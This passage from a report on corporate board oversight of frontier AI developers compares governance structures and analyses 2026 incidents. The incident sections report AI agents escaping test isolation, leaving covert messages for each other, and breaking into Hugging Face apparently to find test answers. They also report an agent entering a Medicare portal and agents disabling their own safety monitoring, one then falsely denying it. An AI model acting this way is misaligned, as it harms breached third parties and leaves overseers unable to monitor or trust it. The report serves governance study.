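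OpenAI's documents also no longer match each other. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, six months before the memorandum, and does not mention the power to halt a release that meets the thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to update it. Meanwhile, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires.

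The difference matters because SB 53's penalties apply to the newer framework. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If so, OpenAI could probably bypass the group without breaking the law.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The memorandum gives the foundation control of the company, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, counts nine of eleven. A director trying to raise money for the company may also have to decide whether to delay its most valuable product. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors on their duties to each board, which is a modest remedy for such a conflict.

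The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. The foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's one-year deadline for adding a second foundation-only director. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

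Christiano is an expert director in the strongest sense, having worked for years on the risk the committee oversees. He also seems willing to disagree in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

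The recusal mentioned in the announcement of Christiano's appointment applies to his other job, as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said he would take no part there in matters related to OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This keeps an OpenAI director from judging OpenAI or its competitors for the government, and does not limit what he can do on the committee.

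All the committee's other members sit on both boards, since Kolter and Christiano are the only foundation directors who do not. They may still count as independent, but Not For Private Gain raises doubts about the independence of some of the company's directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed to both boards in 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

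Part-time directors also need people to check things for them. The memorandum obliges the company to lend the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final say if they disagree. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. Unless it has help that OpenAI has not announced, the committee depends on briefings from the people whose work it reviews, like the boards in Lowry and colleagues' study that learned about security from their own CISO. Borrowed employees would only partly solve this, because they would presumably return to the company afterwards.

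### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its safeguard works mainly through the election of directors. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of them. The Trust holds special Class T shares, which carry the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company.

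Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing in November, says that directors chosen by the Trust will make up a majority of the board. It also says that the seven founders, through a jointly owned company, will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The board has seven seats, so the Trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose three. Investors who bought shares in the listing can vote, but the founders can outvote all of them combined.

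*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post published a month before the listing, lists the members of Anthropic's board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, held two seats, and the investor Yasmin Razavi held a third. The Trust had appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat was vacant.

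The Trust has a dependable majority on Anthropic's board only when it fills all its seats. With one seat empty, the board had three directors from the Trust and three others, so it could split evenly, and Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. To stop a release he supported, the Trust's directors would have needed a vote from outside their group.

The Trust's directors have run large organisations, but none of the three is known for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. This is a little harsh on Narasimhan. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it pointed to his experience of developing and winning approval for more than 35 medicines, and someone who has done that knows how to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell.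 But the board members who know the most about AI are still the Amodeis, who run the company.

Anthropic's directors also have a less demanding duty than OpenAI's. According to the prospectus, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In the earlier example of a $2 billion delay, Anthropic's directors could take the lost sales into account.

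### How shareholders can overrule the Trust

The trustees do not have the final say over whether the Trust continues to exist. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's lawyers explained that a supermajority of shareholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that considered Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's overall, but named this power of investors as a key difference between them.

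Outsiders could not easily tell how the power worked. Loops could not find it in Anthropic's pre-listing charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing changed who could overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the full prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Employees other than the founders receive a new class of share that has no financial value and carries votes on only a few matters, presumably including whether to overrule the Trust.

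This makes it harder for outside investors to remove the Trust to increase their profits. But it gives the power to remove the Trust to people inside the company, whom the Trust's directors supervise. Many of these insiders may have joined Anthropic because they care about safety, which might lead them to protect the Trust. But they may also own ordinary shares that rise in value when a new model sells well. Staff can also side with their managers against a board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

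The Trust could use its power over directors to change Anthropic's leadership, but this is a slow way to stop a single model release. The trustees would have to learn about the model, decide that the directors were wrong, replace some of them, and wait for the new board to overrule the chief executive or appoint another. The threat of replacing directors may have more effect than doing it, because a chief executive who knows that four directors answer to the Trust has a reason to listen to them.

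### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Trust. Directors could then object, but the release did not require their approval.

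The prospectus does not seem to have added such a requirement. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He considers the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees.

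Anthropic's board can intervene even without a specific right to approve models, because it has general authority over the company and can dismiss the chief executive. A right of approval would make intervening easier. Directors who had to sign off on every major model would routinely see the test results. Without that requirement, they have to start a confrontation to intervene, and they will probably do so only in an emergency.

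In the prospectus, Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such companies must have an independent audit committee, but they don't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. The SEC's 2023 disclosure rule covers Anthropic's oversight of cyber risk but not of AI safety, so investors could learn more about how directors oversee the risk of a model being stolen than about how they oversee its behaviour.

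### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

Google's parent company, Alphabet, assigns data privacy and security to its Audit and Compliance Committee. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI to that committee's charter. Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, and it failed. That outcome was nearly inevitable because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes.

Decisions about dangerous capabilities have been made below board level. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with these capabilities went to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council. These councils may know a great deal about the models, but their members work for Google, just as the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for OpenAI.

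Meta has more experience than the others with the kind of committee that the accord describes. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion over privacy violations. The settlement required its board to have an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee had to choose the privacy committee's members, and only a supermajority could remove them. An outside assessor had to report to the privacy committee every quarter.

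That settlement was stricter than the accord, which has no rules on who may appoint or dismiss the committee's members or how often evaluators must report. Meta could copy the arrangement for AI safety. The charter of its Audit and Risk Oversight Committee has also required, since 2018, a yearly review of the main ways people could use the company's services to cause harm. That wording could cover someone using a Meta model to plan an attack, although the board wrote it with social networks in mind.

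Nvidia earns most of its money from chips but also trains and releases models. Its audit committee oversees information security. A new committee would have to decide whether to oversee only Nvidia's own models or also the far more capable ones that customers train on its hardware. The accord's controls apply to a company's models, which suggests the narrower scope.

xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status the following year. Its 2025 risk management framework made employees called risk owners responsible for particular dangers. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, so a board committee would now probably belong to a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. Directors with experience of launch safety could be useful, but AI would have to compete for their time.

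Controlling shareholders are a problem for independent committees at several of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes and Musk holds most of SpaceX's, and both are chief executives. A director with no business ties to either company can still owe the seat to the chief executive whose decisions the committee reviews. Page and Brin have similar power at Alphabet but no longer run it. Nvidia is different because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4% of the shares. OpenAI's memorandum and Anthropic's Trust both address this problem by giving someone other than the chief executive the power to choose directors.

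### Embedded assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

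METR has less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the agreement, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away, and they can draw on the regulator's power to punish it. METR's influence comes from its reputation, since people would notice if it left suddenly or complained that the company had hidden something.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and conversations with employees.

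Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Auditors also normally work to an agreed scope, but this becomes a weakness if managers can exclude the subject that worries them most. For example, a company might let an assessor examine its released models but not the ones its engineers use every day.

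Assessors also learn from talking to employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR during an investigation. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the Safety and Security Committee, among others, that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Whoever is right, an assessor will learn less from employees who are unsure what they may discuss. The committee could ask the assessors privately whether anyone has refused to talk to them.

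It is unclear whether any of these assessors reports directly to a board. OpenAI has presented its programme as part of how it meets the accord, so the findings should reach its board committee. But a committee that received only the published version would know no more than the public. To oversee the company properly, it would need the unredacted version at the same time as management.

### The boards compared

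The table covers the arrangements that the companies' governing documents and policies describe. All six companies also promised a committee under the accord.

| Developer | Body closest to AI safety | Who chooses its members | What it hears | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board | The foundation's board | Briefings on major releases; the chair also sees what the company's directors see | Any release, even one that meets the company's thresholds |
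| Anthropic | Full board of seven | The Trust chooses four, and the founders control the vote on three | Under the 2025 policy, release decisions and the evidence for them | No explicit approval right over releases, but it can replace the chief executive |
| Google | Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee, for security and privacy | Alphabet's board, which the founders can elect | Reports on security and privacy risks | No specific power over model releases |
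| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, for misuse of services | Meta's board, which Zuckerberg can elect | A yearly review of how people could use its services to cause harm | No specific power over model releases |
| Nvidia | Audit committee, for information security | Nvidia's board, with no controlling shareholder | Reports on information security | No specific power over model releases |
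| xAI | Committee due under the accord | Probably SpaceX's board, which Musk can elect | Reports from auditors and internal teams, under the accord | The accord gives it a duty to get problems fixed but no explicit veto |

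## AI incidents as tests of board oversight

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, the strongest step a board can take, but the dismissal lasted only four days. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the worst case, but much less is public about what the directors had heard by then.

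### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. According to Good Morning America, Microsoft announced before his return that it had hired him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI department. That gave unhappy employees an obvious place to go. Most of the directors who had removed Altman soon left the board.

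These directors had often learned about their own company from outside the normal reports. Helen Toner, one of them, testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Tasha McCauley, another former director, said the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

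The concerns that led to the dismissal came from Ilya Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director. Toner testified that Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and that the reason for the dismissal was a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever was in effect an informal reporting line, because he could talk to directors without going through the chief executive, but it was a slow one. He had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

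Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Some of the opposing witnesses had their own interests. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). But Toner described the ChatGPT launch similarly, so that part of Zilis's testimony is fairly well supported.

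The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that a loss of trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, said the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed (KION).

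Taylor also cited a finding that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety. This is limited reassurance, because directors who do not know about a launch cannot ask whether the product is safe. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert witness on nonprofits said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming the lawyer's account was true (Piedmont Exedra).

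The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough support to make the dismissal last. An AI developer depends on researchers who can find another job within days, so they have a kind of veto if they act together. A slower process with a written explanation might have persuaded more of them, but it might also have given Altman time to organise, and nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

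A smaller power, such as delaying a release, may be easier to use. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed releases, apparently without conflict. Outsiders know about the delays only because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had to testify in the same lawsuit. According to UNB, he had declined in 2025 to say whether the committee had ever used its power.

### The Hugging Face incident

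In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The AI agents were not supposed to have open internet access or contact with each other. They found ways around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. They also took control of some of OpenAI's research systems.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), and Not For Private Gain.

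| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin leaving each other messages on an internal server | Nobody |
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents | On-call staff, who decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server | The security team, which repairs it |
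| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | The staff running them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, which announces the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the early July crash did not know about the message board another team had seen in late May. They repaired the server, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests restart. The agents built a new message board within about a day.

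The decision on 27 June looks bad in hindsight, and OpenAI agrees that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It is harder to judge how bad the decision looked at the time, because on-call staff may have dealt with many alerts about odd behaviour in tests, most of them harmless. OpenAI's account does not include the number of alerts.

The reported emails to executives are more troubling. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. Months before the incident, two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

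An executive replied to the warnings with a refusal. That is harder to excuse than ignoring them, which is how the *Times* describes the response. The *Times* account relies on messages the reporters saw and on employees who were not authorised to speak publicly, but OpenAI's own findings support the employees on the main point. The company had a system that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

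### What OpenAI's committee heard

It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about any of this before July. Not For Private Gain looked for evidence of whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes and found none.

If the two employees' emails had reached the committee, it should not have accepted the executives' answer. OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety, so a release date does not justify testing a model with less monitoring. A report through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires would have had to reach the directors, but the emails the *Times* describes went to executives, who had no comparable duty to pass them on.

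The committee may also have focused on the wrong stage of development. Its best-known job is to review models before release, but OpenAI (2026) said the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it never intended to release. The committee could have reviewed every launch carefully and still missed that model. To find the problem, it would have needed reports on models in testing, including any attempts to escape.

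The committee's role is somewhat clearer after the incident. On 21 July OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing the investigation and getting regular briefings on new restrictions, which were slowing research. The company then paused some of its training for two weeks and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A strong committee might force such expensive decisions on management. But OpenAI's later accounts of the pause do not mention the committee, so it may have ordered the pause, approved it or only been told about it.

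OpenAI also brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That scope is reasonable for studying how the agents behaved during the attack, but it leaves out the message board in May, the alert in June and the employees' emails, which matter most to a director who wants to know why nobody stopped the tests. The public account of those weeks therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and journalists.

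State attorneys general may eventually fill some of the gaps. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that others have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a severe alert like the one on 27 June should stop a test by default. The published rules cover staff and managers but do not specify when directors must be told.

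### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the warning through documents that the Australian government released in November:

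- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, after searching through old test and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff read the email during a daily check.
- Nine days after OpenAI sent the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate cyber security.

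OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the break-in, then about four more to tell the victim. The company has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). The Australian government was responsible for several more days of delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026)).

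The released documents concern OpenAI's security team and Australian officials, and the published timeline does not establish when OpenAI's directors learned of the break-in. They had a good opportunity to learn of it in August, because OpenAI found the Medicare case while searching for other misbehaviour after the Hugging Face incident, and the Safety and Security Committee was supposed to be overseeing that investigation. A director did not need to understand hacking to ask whether the company had told every victim. Either the committee did not hear about the case, heard but did not ask, or asked and accepted the delay. None of these is very reassuring, although the second and third would be worse than the first.

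### Weakened monitoring

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. SecurityWeek describes the instructions as ordinary coding work. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

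These brief accounts do not show whether the board learned of the incidents before the public did. The incidents still matter to directors because the reports they receive depend on monitoring. If an agent switches off a monitor, the number of alerts in the next board paper may fall, and a director could easily read that as good news. An expired security certificate left a similar gap in Equifax's monitoring. A useful report would therefore give both the number of alerts and the share of test runs monitored.

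### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three dismissed safety team members mishandled sensitive information. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but gave no specifics. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

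Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site.

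Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers are defending their reputations and OpenAI is defending a decision that looks bad so soon after the incident. Wang has explained why she still had access, but not whether she used it after she stopped recruiting. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing the details of a personnel matter, but without those details outsiders cannot check its version.

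In their letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Unlike outsiders, the Safety and Security Committee could review the evidence of misconduct in private and interview METR. Whether it has done so is not public. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, so the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR has not come true so far.

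### Anthropic's break-ins and risk report

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had also found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Meta reported a similar problem. Not For Private Gain attributes these cases to companies accidentally leaving models in environments without proper isolation, and considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

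It is unclear when Anthropic's directors, or the trustees who choose most of them, heard about its cases. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to search their records. If so, a developer that has reported nothing may have better isolation or may not have looked, so counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as counts of reported breaches.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of what a board might have been told. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reviewed the report in November and concluded that it understated the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) uses internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October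 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

The rate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing may have been unrelated to METR's findings.

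A director who relied on the August report would have thought the company was further from its own threshold than it was. Management may not have intended to mislead the board, since the pace of research is hard to measure and may have changed between August and October. Still, this is a fairly clear example of outside assurance correcting management's account within about three months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason does not apply to Anthropic's directors, who could ask for the full version.

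### Weeks instead of years

The break-ins at OpenAI partly fit the pattern at Equifax and Microsoft, where known weaknesses stayed in place. Staff at OpenAI saw the agents misbehaving, but the information did not reach people who would have stopped the tests. At Capital One, by contrast, directors did hear about some of the problems. Nothing published so far establishes that OpenAI's directors knew about the agents' escapes and ignored them.

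The events at OpenAI unfolded much faster, however. Equifax's auditors described its patching problems two years before the breach. At OpenAI, a little over six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face. Large US companies' boards meet about once every seven weeks on average, so all of this could happen between two meetings. A list of repairs more than a year overdue might have helped Equifax's board, but it would not have included any of the events at OpenAI.

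A board could respond by setting rules in advance. For example, it could require managers to call the committee's chair within a day if an agent escapes a test, and to pause similar tests until someone outside the research team agrees to restart them. Under the first rule, OpenAI's committee would probably have heard about the escape in late May, if the team that saw it had recognised it as an escape. Employees had reportedly complained about monitoring months before July, so a committee meeting on an ordinary schedule would have had time to address the complaint if anyone had passed it on.

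These cases are too few to show how well boards oversee AI developers in general. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, partly because its incident was the largest and partly because it published a long account. A company that did not disclose similar escapes would look better. Several important claims also rest on testimony in a lawsuit between competitors, accounts from anonymous employees, or a company's description of its own mistakes.

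OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires it to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first report to disclose how the committee learned of each incident and what it did in response, which could settle one of the main uncertainties.

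## How AI risk differs from cyber risk

The board of a frontier AI developer has to oversee at least four kinds of risk. A thief could steal a model, the model could break into other organisations' systems, customers could misuse it, or the company could lose control of it. Theft closely resembles ordinary cyber risk, break-ins and misuse partly resemble it, and loss of control resembles it least.

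Security and safety specialists also look for different sources of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that threat modelling, a standard security method, aims to protect a system from its surroundings, while a safety assessment looks for harm the system itself could do. For a lift, a threat model would cover someone tampering with the controls, and a safety assessment would also cover the doors closing on a passenger when nobody has tampered with anything. A developer could therefore truthfully tell its board that it has done threat modelling on a new model without having examined what the model might do by itself. The paper warns that borrowing security terms without the rigour behind them can create a false sense of safety.

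### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the weights are worth stealing. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

The controls for protecting model weights are much the same as for a customer database. The company limits who can access them, watches for unusual access and restricts how much data can leave its servers. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. A former bank CISO would understand this control, and an auditor could test it.

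A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights the way a bank cancels stolen card numbers. The thieves may also work for a foreign government, and *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. The developer's board can ask management the same questions a retailer's board would ask, but it needs to set a higher standard for the answers.

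### Models that break into systems

A break-in by an AI model, such as the one at Hugging Face, is like any other cyberattack for the victim, but the model's developer has to keep its own system in rather than keep intruders out. The closest equivalent in cyber security is an employee who misuses legitimate access. Security teams know how to limit that risk by giving people only the access they need and recording what they do. But an employee works at human speed and can be deterred by the threat of dismissal. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they may try every route out of a test environment far faster than staff can read the alerts.

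### Misuse by customers

A customer might use a model to write ransomware or get help growing a dangerous virus. Banks face a similar problem with money launderers, and they also deal with it by checking customers' identities and monitoring their activity.

Some of this risk is measurable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting limits on models based on expected harm, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The method breaks a risk into typical scenarios, estimates the harm people would do without AI, and then estimates how much a model would add, using its test scores as a guide to its abilities.

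Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks on hospitals each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new AI model raised the success rate to 6%, it would add $20 million, which directors could compare with the cost of stronger safeguards. These numbers are invented, but researchers can check real estimates for cyberattacks against public data on past incidents, as the paper does. There have been far fewer biological attacks to learn from, so a similar estimate for them would be mostly guesswork.

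It can also be unclear whether the safety team or the security team is responsible for misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues that safety work should concentrate on unintended harm, while others define safety to include malicious use. A board should make sure that its safety and security chiefs don't each think misuse is the other's job.

### Loss of control over a misaligned model

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. People lose control of a model when they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and Christiano describes how this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. For example, an agent rewarded whenever its code passes a test might learn to alter the test. A more capable agent might also disable the monitor that would have caught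 it.

Access limits and good monitoring help with AI risk as well as cyber risk. But a company can usually recover from a breach, and Equifax is still in business after its own, whereas Christiano thinks losing control of a superintelligent system would be permanent and could kill most people.

The probability is also much harder to estimate. Christiano says his figures do not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an agenda for AI safety research, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not extend its method for misuse to AI that automates AI research, the development Christiano fears could lead to loss of control.

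### What a board can measure

Several things make cyber risk easier for a board to oversee than AI safety:

| | Cyber security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Two decades of reported breaches at thousands of companies | A small number of cases, mostly described by the developers |
| Control standards | Shared standards, such as the card industry's, and regulators' rules | Mostly each developer's own |
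| Insurance prices | An established market | Insurers are excluding many AI losses |
| Experts | Scarce, but spread across many industries | Mostly at AI companies |
| Tested metrics | Direct checks of logins, patches and backups | Tests that are hard to repeat or interpret |
| Time to react | Two years at Equifax | About six weeks at OpenAI |

Metrics may be the weakest of these for AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that methods for measuring AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. It listed three ways a test can mislead. A model may score well because it is good at taking tests, for instance if it saw the questions in training. Its results may not carry over to real use, as when it refuses a dangerous request in the laboratory but answers once a customer splits the request into harmless-looking steps. Or the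 test may not measure what its name suggests, because concepts such as deception are hard to define.

Cyber metrics have problems as well. A director who learns that 98% of servers have the latest patch still does not know how likely a breach is. But the 98% is at least a fact about the servers, which do not behave differently when audited. Some AI models, by contrast, can tell when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests may not be typical.

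Developers' standards are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero on its criterion for measurable security targets. The developer had promised controls that would make it "extremely difficult" for certain attackers to steal its weights. An auditor cannot verify that promise, but could verify a promise that no single employee can copy the weights. The minimum standards promised under the White House Accord could help, but each company will have its own, so a director may struggle to compare them.

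### Insurance prices and experts

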